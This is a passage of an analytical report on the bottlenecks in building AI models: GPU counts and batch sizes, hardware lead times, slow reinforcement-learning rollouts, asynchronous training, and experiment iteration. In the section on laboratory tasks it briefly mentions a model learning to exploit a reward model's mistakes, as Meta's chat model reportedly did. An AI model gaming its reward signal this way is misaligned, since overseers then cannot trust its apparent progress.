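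All three models did best with batches of about 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, while developers of similar models have usually used 512 to 2,048 sequences. With batches of 64, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.977 on text it hadn't trained on, compared with 3.124 with batches of 512. The large batches eventually gave a lower loss on the training data but a higher one on new text, a sign that the model was memorising its examples. The noise in small batches probably makes memorising harder. Repeating the comparison on three separate sets of data changed the losses by only a few thousandths, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

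Training with small batches is slow, however. After Min adjusted the training method for repeated data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best after 32 passes with batches of 64, or about 122,000 updates. With batches of 512, it did best after 28 passes, or about 13,400 updates. The smaller batches produced the better model but took about nine times as many updates, which have to run one after another.

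The right number of GPUs therefore depends on the deadline. With time for 8,000 updates, 64 GPUs and a large batch produced the best 1.5-billion-parameter model, but with time for 32,000, 16 GPUs and a smaller batch did better than 64. By then, batches of 512 would have gone through the data 67 times, more than twice as often as was useful. A developer with 64 GPUs and the longer deadline would do better to use 16 and leave the other 48 for other work.

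Extra GPUs can still help if the developer uses them to speed up each update instead of enlarging the batch. This means giving each GPU fewer sequences or dividing the model more finely. Min simulated the effect for H100s, with the batch fixed at 1,024 sequences:

| Parameters | GPUs | Seconds per update | Speedup | GPU time used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 → 1,024 | 0.60 → 0.22 | 2.7 times | 2.9 times |
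| 8 billion | 512 → 2,048 | 1.00 → 0.60 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 32 billion | 2,048 → 8,192 | 1.95 → 0.70 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times |
| 70 billion | 4,096 → 32,768 | 2.10 → 0.56 | 3.75 times | 2.1 times |

For the smallest model, eight times as many GPUs make training 2.7 times as fast. The 70-billion-parameter model gains more, but it can use at most 32,768 GPUs. Dividing its layers among twice as many would raise the time per update from 0.56 to 0.59 seconds because of the added communication. These figures come from a model of the hardware that Min fitted to published measurements, and nobody ran most of the configurations. They are useful mainly for showing how quickly the returns fall.

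Min also extrapolated the results to a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of data. Getting almost all the possible benefit from the data would take about 214 passes with batches of 1,536 sequences, or 340 million updates. At 2.1 seconds per update, training would take 22.6 years on 6,144 H100s, and still six years with the 3.75-fold speedup from the simulation.

Min warns that this is an extreme extrapolation and that the numbers are only illustrative. The model is about 47 times as large as the largest one in the experiments, and the dataset is more than 3,000 times as large as the largest one used. The formula for batch size is based on only twelve observations and fits them loosely. A developer also wouldn't have to train for so long, since the last passes improve the model very little. Still, the estimate illustrates that a run can take too long to be feasible even when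 the developer can afford the GPUs.

Some methods try to get around the sequence of updates by training several copies of the model separately for a while, then combining them. Min tested one called DiLoCo, with 32 updates between combinations. It didn't consistently lower the loss, but it raised accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points over ordinary training with the same number of updates. Min considers this promising but not conclusive.

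Repeating data can also replace some data collection. The best run that repeated 1 billion tokens matched a single pass over roughly 6 to 8 billion different tokens with the same batch size. A team waiting for new data could use its GPUs this way if it has time for the extra passes.

### Getting the GPUs

We have assumed so far that GPUs are available immediately, but in practice, whether they help at all can depend on how long they take to arrive. Suppose a run will take 145 days on the developer's existing GPUs, and the developer orders the same number again on the first day. If the new GPUs arrive after L days and double the speed from then on, the run ends on day (145 + L) ÷ 2. With a 30-day wait, it ends on day 88, and with a 90-day wait, on day 118. With a half-year wait, the GPUs arrive after the run has finished.

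Using figures up to mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated typical lead times for different amounts of spending:

| What the developer has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
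| Pay for a major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Pay for a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Cloud companies often rent out hundreds or a few thousand GPUs for weeks or months, and Google accepts some reservations six hours to three days before they start. Movie Gen Video could be trained in two weeks on 3,300 GPUs, which is near the upper end of those rental sizes. A developer of a video model might therefore be able to rent enough GPUs within days, while one who wants 20,000 would probably have to order them six months ahead.

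The best-known exception to these lead times is Colossus, the cluster of more than 100,000 H100s that xAI built to train Grok 3. xAI had tried to get the computing power from Oracle's cloud but built its own cluster to start sooner. xAI finished it in 122 days, while a typical project of that size takes one to two years. Buying that many GPUs alone usually takes longer than 122 days, so xAI must have received them unusually quickly or ordered them before the 122 days began.

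Even 122 days is longer than the three months xAI set for Grok Imagine, so a team with that deadline can't plan on a cluster that hasn't been started. It can rent GPUs, take them from other projects in the company, or use a cluster that is nearly finished. When Ethan He asked how much additional GPUs would help, he could only have meant GPUs from those sources.

Larger projects have several lead times, and if the developer starts everything together, the longest one determines when the project is finished. According to Epoch AI, the main chip-making equipment takes 12 to 18 months to deliver, plus time to install it and reach full production. Large power plants in the United States have taken two to six years to build. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre, which will need more than 1.5 gigawatts, to be ready in late 2029 or 2030, a lead time of four to five years. Data-centre companies can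 shorten the wait by opening a site one building at a time. Crusoe, for example, planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts in Abilene, Texas, in 2026, two years after construction began.

From these figures, Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. This fits the table, where four tenfold increases, from $30 million to $300 billion, add four to five years. The estimate is rough, though, and in its closing caveat Epoch AI gives eight months as the expected increase and four months as plausible.

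The longer lead times could slow the growth of computing considerably. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of computing, by Epoch AI's estimate, and that stock was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. With an extra year of lead time for each tenfold increase, the date moves to about 2035. This slowdown applies to a company's whole stock of GPUs, so its largest training run could keep growing for a year or two if the company gave it a bigger share of them.

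The argument assumes that investors approve a tenfold expansion, then wait to see what the resulting models earn before paying for the next one. But if tests of AI systems predicted revenue well, investors could approve the next cluster before the last one was finished, and the lead times would overlap instead of adding up. Developers can also apply for permits before they have all the money. Epoch AI accepts that such measures could reduce the delay but doubts that they could remove it.

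In its 2024 report on growth in AI training to 2030, Epoch AI expected electricity to be the first constraint and chip production the second. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts, compared with 27 megawatts for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The limits on chip production were high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory next to each chip) and advanced packaging (the process that joins the two). But Epoch AI thought electricity would be easier to expand, because many companies can build power stations and could add a lot of capacity within three to five years of deciding to. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and memory, and building new factories for them takes specialised workers as well as money.

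## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

Even a developer with plenty of GPUs may have to wait during reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training examples by attempting tasks. The model makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, at each task in a batch, and a grader scores them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, and the updated model starts on the next batch.

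In a common version of the method, the training program compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same task. Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a task, and a success scores 1 and a failure 0. If four attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The program can't calculate the average until all 16 attempts have finished.

In the simplest design, training waits for every attempt in the batch, and new attempts wait for the update:

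time = number of updates × (longest rollout + time to grade and update)

If the longest attempt in every batch takes an hour, 1,000 updates take at least 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. If it takes eight hours, the same updates take at least 333 days, more than twice as long as the 145-day pre-training run calculated earlier.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75 percent of its pre-training compute, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025). Ten thousand GPUs could do that much computing in 10 hours if none of them had to wait.

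The number of updates also varies a lot between projects. Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 7,400 updates. On the 80 GPUs they describe for a single run, that would take 52 days, or about 10 minutes per update. If each update had waited for a one-hour attempt, the run would have taken at least 308 days.

### Why more GPUs don't shorten an attempt

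A language model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. Reasoning models may need 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens take 33 minutes. A model working on a practical task also has to wait whenever it runs a command or a test.

Extra machines let the model make more attempts at once, but each attempt still has to go through its steps in order. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training with up to 32,000 environments on about 400 machines.

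Spreading the same attempts over more GPUs saves much time only while each GPU has more attempts than it can run at once without slowing down. In *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025), the total output of an H100 running a model with 7 billion parameters rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous attempts, up to 128. Doubling the number of GPUs to cut the attempts on each from 64 to 32 therefore saves little time, because a GPU takes nearly as long to finish 32 attempts as 64.

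Many of those GPUs then sit idle while the last attempts finish. In a coding task that *Heddle* (2026) examines, the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median one. If the slowest takes an hour, half the attempts finish in less than 15 minutes. *WAR* (2026) concludes that adding workers isn't enough when a few long attempts hold up the rest.

Making the updates faster helps even less. When a model with 8 billion parameters learned to fix software in an experiment in *PEARL* (2026), rollouts took 81.8 percent of the total time even though they had four times as many GPUs as training. Instant updates would have made the whole process only about 1.2 times as fast.

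### Training while attempts are still running

Asynchronous training runs attempts on one group of GPUs and updates the model on another. The first group starts a new attempt whenever one finishes, and the second updates the model as soon as it has enough scored attempts, so a slow attempt no longer holds up the whole batch. *PEARL* notes that industrial developers increasingly train this way.

*AREAL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on NVIDIA H800 GPUs. Both runs in each pair used the same number of GPUs and training steps. The scores are percentages on a maths test for the two smaller models and a programming test for the two larger ones.

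| Parameters | GPUs | Hours, waiting for all attempts | Hours, asynchronous | Score, waiting | Score, asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 41.0 | 14.8 | 42.0 | 42.2 |
| 7 billion | 192 | 57.7 | 25.4 | 63.0 | 63.1 |
| 14 billion | 256 | 48.8 | 21.9 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| 32 billion | 384 | 51.1 | 31.1 | 61.2 | 61.0 |

The smallest model trained 2.8 times as fast and the largest 1.6 times as fast, with almost no difference in quality. The 2.8 figure somewhat overstates the gain, because the baseline is a version of the new system that waits. A competing system that also waits would have needed 33.6 hours to train the smallest model, so the new system was 2.3 times as fast as that one.

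The cost of asynchronous training is stale data. By the time an attempt finishes, the developer may have updated the model several times, and the attempt shows what an older version would have done. Fu and colleagues limited how many versions behind an attempt could be, and measured the effect on the 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Versions behind, at most | Tokens trained on per second | Maths score, uncorrected | Maths score, corrected |
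|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 128,700 | 42.0 | – |
| 1 | 269,300 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 356,600 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 371,700 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 382,400 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| No limit | 396,800 | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Most of the extra speed comes from letting attempts fall one or two versions behind. Removing the limit makes training only 7 percent faster than a limit of 8 and lowers the score by four points, even with the correction. The very low uncorrected score at a limit of 4 doesn't fit the pattern, so individual runs may vary a good deal.

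The correction has two parts. First, the training program gives a token more weight if the recent model is more likely to choose it than the old model was. A token with a 20 percent chance under the old model and a 30 percent chance under the recent one counts 1.5 times as much. Second, the correction changes the reference version used in PPO, a standard method that stops an update from moving the model too far from that reference. The reference is usually the version that made the attempts, which pulls the model back towards an older and worse version. Fu and colleagues instead use the version from just before the update.

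Other results suggest that a little staleness is harmless. Khatri and colleagues found that staleness limits of 4 and 8 updates worked equally well. But *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) cites a result by Hou and colleagues that training on practical tasks collapses beyond a certain staleness unless the developer corrects for it.

A limit on staleness puts a minimum on the time between updates. Piché and colleagues calculate the greatest staleness as the time for the longest attempt divided by the time for one update. Turning this around gives:

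time per update ≥ longest rollout ÷ greatest staleness allowed

If attempts take eight hours and training can use attempts that are up to eight updates old, the developer can make one update an hour. The 1,000 updates then take 42 days instead of 333, but the developer needs enough machines to run about eight batches of attempts at once. Adding GPUs to make updates more often than once an hour wouldn't help, because the attempts would be too old to use by the time they finished.

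### Keeping unfinished attempts

When new weights are ready, many systems pause every attempt, load the weights and continue from the same point, so that the machines generating attempts don't have to wait for the slowest one to finish. In tests by Fu and colleagues, this raised the rate of generation by 12 percent for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) describes the same approach for practical tasks, where a long job can continue through several updates.

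Piché and colleagues tested their system on 128 H100 GPUs, using 48 to generate attempts at maths problems and 80 to train a 7-billion-parameter model on those attempts. The model learned about twice as fast as with a conventional system that made 32 updates from each large set of attempts. The factor of two is approximate because they partly estimated the conventional system's speed from a smaller set-up. In a longer run with larger batches, the model scored 84.6 percent on one maths test and 19.8 percent on a harder one. An earlier model trained on the same problems had scored about 82 and 20 percent.

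One disadvantage is that different versions of the model write different parts of an attempt. The software must also either recalculate the model's cache, a store of intermediate results for the text so far, which takes time, or keep using the cache that the old weights produced. Piché and colleagues kept the old cache and found that this changed the model's behaviour only slightly. *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids both problems by letting each machine finish a small group of attempts before it loads new weights, and tries to reduce the waiting by scheduling the work carefully.

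Very long attempts can still become too old. The training system in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) discards an attempt if too many versions of the model contributed to it, which wastes hours of work when the attempt is long. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) ignores only the tokens that are too old and trains the model on the rest.

A limit of 8 updates may be too strict, because a recent version of the model writes the later parts of a continued attempt. In the experiment by Piché and colleagues, training stayed stable even though some tokens were about 50 updates old. If a lag of 50 updates also worked for eight-hour attempts, 1,000 updates would take about a week. But the experiment used maths answers that took minutes, and a model may not learn as well from an eight-hour attempt that a much weaker version of it began.

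### Cutting attempts short

A developer can also limit the length of an attempt. Khatri and colleagues stopped long answers by inserting a sentence to tell the model that its time was up and it should give a final answer. This doesn't always work, and training usually became unstable when 10 to 15 percent of answers ran out of space before they were finished.

A tight limit can also make the final model worse. When Khatri and colleagues raised the maximum from 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the estimated ceiling on the model's score rose from 61 to 64.5 percent. But the model needed 11,272 GPU-hours to make half of its total improvement, compared with 2,542 with the shorter limit. On 80 GPUs, that is almost six days instead of 32 hours. The shorter limit might be reasonable for a team with only two or three days for this stage, but probably not for one with a month.

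Another option is to start more attempts than necessary and train on whichever finish first, but the model may then learn mostly from short attempts. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* describes this problem at the start of asynchronous training, when no long attempts have finished yet, and warns that the model could learn a false connection between length and reward. Solar Open 2's developers therefore generate several batches' worth of attempts before the first update, which delays the start of training but gives long attempts time to finish.

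If an attempt runs out of time, the grader can still give it credit for what it achieved. *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this for large programming projects. If every unfinished attempt received the same failing score, a nearly complete program would score no better than an empty folder. Partial credit requires a grader that can judge unfinished work, which is harder to build than one that only checks whether the final program runs.

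### Faster generation and shorter tasks

If its GPUs are overloaded, a developer can speed up attempts by running fewer at once on each GPU, but it then needs more GPUs for the same number of attempts. Kourabi and Patel point out that hard tasks make this trade-off worse, because a model that rarely succeeds needs many attempts to produce a few successes to learn from.

Faster generation doesn't speed up the tools the model uses. If an eight-hour attempt consists of five hours of generating tokens and three hours of running programs, doubling the generation speed cuts it to five and a half hours. In *Heddle*'s coding example, tool time and generation time both varied widely between attempts, so faster GPUs may barely shorten the slowest attempt.

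Training on shorter tasks avoids the wait if the skills carry over to long ones, which is uncertain for tasks that take days, for the reasons given in the discussion of human data. Shorter tasks are safer for choosing a training method. Khatri and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 12,000 tokens in most of their experiments to get results sooner, and the method they chose also worked with longer answers. In their largest run, results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours accurately predicted those from the next 50,000.

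A developer may also need far fewer than 1,000 updates. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba trained Qwen 3.8, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, to write whole software projects from a description. Its score rose from 52.5 to 58.5 percent after 48 updates. Even if the attempts for each update had taken eight hours, all 48 updates would have taken only 16 days. But the model was already very capable, and a weaker one could need many more updates to learn the same skill.

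### Whether developers have reached this limit

Alibaba comes closest to reporting that slow attempts, or rollouts, set the pace of training. Wang and colleagues describe attempts that last for hours and involve hundreds of exchanges between the model and its tools. They explain that waiting for a batch of attempts to finish can take much longer than updating the model, which leaves the training GPUs idle. *INTELLECT-3* also calls long rollouts a major bottleneck in large-scale reinforcement learning.

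Even with asynchronous training, Alibaba wasted GPU time when it assigned a fixed set of GPUs to training and the rest to running attempts. The training GPUs were underused, and the others became idle whenever many attempts ended together. Wang and colleagues wrote software that moves GPUs between the two jobs as needed. In their tests, it was 1.38 to 1.78 times as fast as a fixed division and 1.21 to 1.85 times as fast as a system that switches all the GPUs together. Final scores were about the same.

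These developers complain about idle GPUs and slow training, but none seems to have publicly blamed a late release on slow rollouts. Rollout time clearly limited how fast they could do reinforcement learning, but it would have delayed a release only if reinforcement learning was on the critical path.

### Tasks whose results take days

Piché and colleagues expect that a developer with enough computing power will eventually be limited by how fast the model can generate an answer and how long the environment takes to respond. The environment's response time may matter more as models take on work outside a chat window.

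For software tasks, engineers can often reduce the response time. A model that runs a 20-minute build ten times during one attempt spends 3 hours and 20 minutes waiting. Faster processors can shorten the builds, and build tools can skip parts that haven't changed. The GPUs can also work on other attempts during a build. Fu and colleagues use ordinary processors to run the tests that grade programs while the GPUs continue with other attempts, so short tests add little to the total time.

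Laboratory work is harder to speed up. Suppose an attempt ends with an experiment that takes three days, and ignore the time for everything else:

| | 48 updates | 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Each update waits for its results | 144 days | 8.2 years |
| Results may be up to 8 updates old | 18 days | 375 days |

Eighteen days would fit into a three-month project, but the laboratory would need to run many experiments at once. Khatri and colleagues usually used 768 attempts per update. At that rate, 48 updates would require almost 37,000 experiments, with about 6,100 running at any one time. Using fewer attempts per update would make each update noisier, so the model would probably need more updates.

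The developer could instead train a reward model to predict the experiments' results, so that updates don't have to wait for the laboratory. But the main model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as Meta's chat model did, so the laboratory would still have to check some of the predictions.

AI research itself can be just as slow. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* describes an AI agent that spent ten days trying to reproduce Hou and colleagues' result. If a developer used tasks of that length for reinforcement learning and waited for each batch to finish before updating the model, 48 updates would take 480 days. Training on attempts up to 8 updates old would reduce this to 60 days, if the model can learn from attempts that started more than a week earlier. A developer with a three-month deadline would probably have to grade parts of such projects instead of waiting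 for them to finish.

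## How fast a lab can run experiments

Before its final training run, a developer has to choose the data, the model's design and dozens of settings. It does this largely by training other, mostly small models and comparing the results. Ethan He told Latent Space that the most important thing in training models is how many iterations a team can do per day. He described an iteration as changing the data or the algorithm, training a model, perhaps a small one, and evaluating it.

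This is one engineer's testimony, and he didn't say how many iterations Grok Imagine took. But his description makes it possible to see where the time goes. In this invented example, one iteration takes 8 days:

| Step | Days | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an idea | 0.5 | Experience with similar models |
| Write the code and prepare the data | 3 | Coding models, reusable software |
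| Wait for GPUs | 1 | More GPUs or fewer people sharing them |
| Train | 2 | More GPUs or a smaller test model |
| Evaluate | 0.5 | Automatic tests |
| Decide what to do next | 1 | Fewer meetings |

The team can finish 11 of these cycles in 90 days. Halving the training time allows 12, and halving the coding time allows 13. No single step takes up enough of the cycle that greatly speeding it up would add many more cycles.

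A lab can finish many experiments a day even if each one is slow. With 40 experiments under way, each on an 8-day cycle, it finishes five a day but still waits 8 days for any particular result. It can answer 12 unrelated questions in 8 days, but needs 96 days if each question depends on the previous answer. Only a chain of dependent experiments like this sets a minimum build time, and extra GPUs reduce that time only if they speed up the individual runs.

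Running more experiments at once also risks duplication. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a factory owner who doubles all the inputs can at least make twice as many of the same goods, whereas a research team that repeats another team's work has mostly wasted its effort, because one copy of an idea is enough.

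### Waiting for GPUs

Researchers wait longer for GPUs as the cluster gets busier, and the wait grows much faster than the workload. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average wait when jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and take turns on one cluster:

average wait = average job length × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Share of time the cluster is busy | Average wait for a one-day job |
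|---|---|
| 50% | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 days |
| 90% | 9 days |
| 95% | 19 days |

Real clusters do better than this because they run many small jobs side by side, and managers can let urgent ones go first. Still, trying to keep every GPU busy makes researchers wait longer. In the 8-day example, raising GPU use from 50 to 80 percent would lengthen the iteration to 11 days.

Labs are strongly tempted to fill the cluster anyway. One of the Latent Space hosts pointed out that an experimenter may be using thousands of GPUs that other researchers want, and Ethan He agreed that this was stressful. For a team with a three-month deadline, though, leaving some GPUs idle may be a smaller loss than making everybody wait.

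### Whether small bugs matter most

Ethan He claims that fixing small bugs improves a model more than new algorithms do. This is hard to check, because a bug that makes a model slightly worse may not produce an error message. For example, a captioning program that drops the last sentence of every description would run without errors.

The available records mostly measure GPU time. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examines the development of Moshi, a speech model, and finds that failed runs used about a tenth of the development compute. Another tenth went to ablations, in which researchers remove or change one component to see how much it matters. These figures don't measure how much the model improved when researchers fixed the causes of failed runs.

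OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, offers some indirect support. It lists catching bugs as one of the steps that must go right before a new idea improves a model. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents, AI systems that write and run code, took over some of this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Researchers evidently spent a lot of time on faults, though a fault that stops an experiment is easier to notice than one that only lowers quality.

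The long record of better algorithms is the best reason for doubt. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to pre-train a language model to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. A team that only fixed bugs would soon fall behind. However, researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute doesn't explain, so the estimate may include gains from cleaner data and corrected mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an essay by Beren Millidge, who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data.

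The two views are compatible because they can apply to different periods. Fixing bugs can only bring a model up to the quality its design allows, so the gains eventually run out. A team with three months, a standard design and a pipeline that nobody has used before may have many bugs worth fixing and little time to invent new methods. Over several years, new methods should matter more.

### Testing ideas on small models

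Developers keep iterations short by testing ideas on small models. Training compute is usually estimated as 6 × parameters × tokens, so a model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, needs a hundredth of the compute. If the full run takes 30 days on 1,000 GPUs, the small one takes about 7 hours on the same GPUs, or 3 days on 100 of them.

To predict how an idea will work at full size, researchers train models of several sizes and fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* describes this stage for a family of Arabic language models. Before training the main models, which have up to 13 billion parameters, the developers used 16,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to a week on 100 GPUs, to choose how to split text into tokens, which data to mix and what settings to use, and to estimate how performance would scale.

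The danger is that the curves may cross. Suppose a team compares two training methods, where a lower loss is better:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss with method A | Loss with method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 3.00 | 3.05 |
| 10²¹ | 2.70 | 2.71 |
| 10²² | 2.43 | 2.42 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.97 | 1.91 |

In this invented case, each tenfold increase in compute cuts A's loss by 10 percent and B's by 11 percent. A team that tested only the two smallest sizes and picked the lower loss would choose A and end up with a worse model. Fitting curves to the two sizes would favour B, but an error of 0.03 in one of the small runs could reverse that prediction.

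Gundlach and others, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, estimate that pre-training algorithms have improved about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold a year for the largest. Over three years, those rates compound to 3.4-fold and almost 16-fold. This suggests that many of the improvements that mattered most in large models would have looked unimpressive in small tests. One possible reason for the difference is that developers expected compute to grow and looked for methods that suited large models.

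Short tests can mislead, like small ones. In reinforcement learning experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the tighter of two limits on answer length gave faster gains at first but a lower estimated final score. A team that stopped both runs early would probably have chosen the tighter one.

Some problems don't appear in small tests. Noor's developers expected debugging to take significantly more resources for a larger model, partly because of numerical instabilities, where rounding errors or extreme values disrupt training. Training the smallest *K2-Horizon* model gave little indication of how often the larger ones would need rollbacks. A cautious team therefore tests its chosen method at one or two intermediate sizes before the final run. Each test takes longer than the previous one and can't start until that one's result is in, so the tests add to the minimum build time.

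### How much computing goes into experiments

AI companies spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a post published by Epoch AI, estimated the split for three companies:

| Company | Period of spending | Spending on R&D computing | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
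| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public in January 2026. The OpenAI figures come from an earlier Epoch AI estimate. For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu added up the cost of the final runs for models released in a period of the same length that began one quarter later, because a company pays for the computing some months before it releases the model. They calculated the cost of each run from its FLOP:

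cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu used a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for most models, utilisation of roughly 15 to 35 percent for pre-training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. At 25 percent utilisation and $2.25 per GPU-hour, a run of 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of Meta's Movie Gen Video, would cost about $4 million. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn from these ranges to see how uncertain the estimate was.

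Final training's share of spending is quite uncertain. Final training of MiniMax's video model, Hailuo 02, may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes the experiments for Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed total omits research on its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3 percent. The post also gives two ranges for utilisation during reinforcement learning, 5 to 20 percent in the main text and 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, and the lower range would make those runs more expensive. None of these uncertainties seems likely to raise final training's share above half.

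These are shares of spending. Experiments tend to use GPUs less fully than final runs do, because jobs fail and GPUs sit idle while people debug. Experiments therefore account for a smaller share of FLOP than of spending. The other 80 or 90 percent also includes basic research, synthetic data and models the companies never released.

Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured GPU time directly for Olmo 3, a family of open language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Development, including failed runs and tests of different settings, took 82.2 percent of 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting the generation of synthetic data. The share varied by stage:

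| Stage | Share of GPU-hours used for development |
|---|---|
| Pre-training | 68.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 91–93% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 97.1% |
| Mid-training and choosing the data mix | 97.5% |

The later stages have high shares partly because their final runs are short and the team tried many versions of each. Morrison and colleagues had earlier found that development took about half of the compute for models that relied mainly on pre-training. They attribute the increase to the number of stages. A model that needs only pre-training has one main round of development, while Olmo 3 had at least six.

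Experiments can take a much smaller share when a project is simple. The early research for Noor used 10.7 megawatt-hours of electricity and the main training runs used 41.6, so the research took about a fifth of the combined total. For Moshi, the language model was the most standard part, and final runs made up a much higher share of its compute than they did for the other parts. A team can avoid many experiments by using a design that others have already tested.

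On 1,000 GPUs, Olmo 3's final runs would take about 62 days and its development work about 285 days. To finish in three months, a lab would need several times as many GPUs, or it would have to start out knowing most of what the development work would show. Ethan He had learned roughly what to do from building Cosmos, which probably spared xAI many experiments.

Denain and Wu reason that a company behind the leaders should need fewer experiments, because it can read the leaders' papers, train on their models' output or know that something is possible. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, although Z.ai is also behind, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

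AI also makes it easier to reuse published results. One benchmark tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

### When coding takes hours instead of weeks

Ethan He expects faster coding to make compute the bottleneck again. When his team was building Grok Imagine in mid-2025, coding models weren't good enough to help much. By December they were extremely good, although they sometimes wrote thousands of lines of tangled code that neither he nor the model could fix. He says that writing a new algorithm or generating synthetic data used to take a few weeks, during which a researcher might have no experiments to run. A coding model can now do this in a few hours, so the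 researcher wants GPUs immediately.

Suppose coding takes two weeks and training takes one:

14 + 7 = 21 days

If coding takes a few hours, the iteration takes a little over 7 days, which is about three times as fast. Even instant coding wouldn't make it much faster, so to speed it up further the researcher has to shorten the training run.

The gain can disappear entirely if several researchers share the GPUs. Assume that a training run needs the whole cluster for a week, and that the researchers take turns:

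| Researchers | Runs in 12 weeks, slow coding | Runs in 12 weeks, fast coding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 12 | 12 |

With three researchers, the cluster was already busy all the time. When they code faster, each of them spends two weeks waiting for a turn instead of writing code. The lab will progress faster only if it gets more GPUs, shortens its runs or chooses better experiments. More GPUs may not come quickly, since a new cluster usually takes a year or two to build.

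### What happened when AI wrote more of the code

The most detailed evidence on faster coding comes from outside AI research. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, Hao He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues normally review before merging it.

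The company came close to the goal only in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and kept growing with experience, until it had roughly doubled after nine months. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces, because their code changes became larger. The gains were concentrated in newer code and barely appeared in old code.

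The number of changes per reviewer doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more of the changes than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers had to undo changes at the same rate as before, so quality had not visibly suffered by the end of the study. The study by He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own earlier output, but developers chose when to start using AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. The researchers also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it put no limits on AI use.

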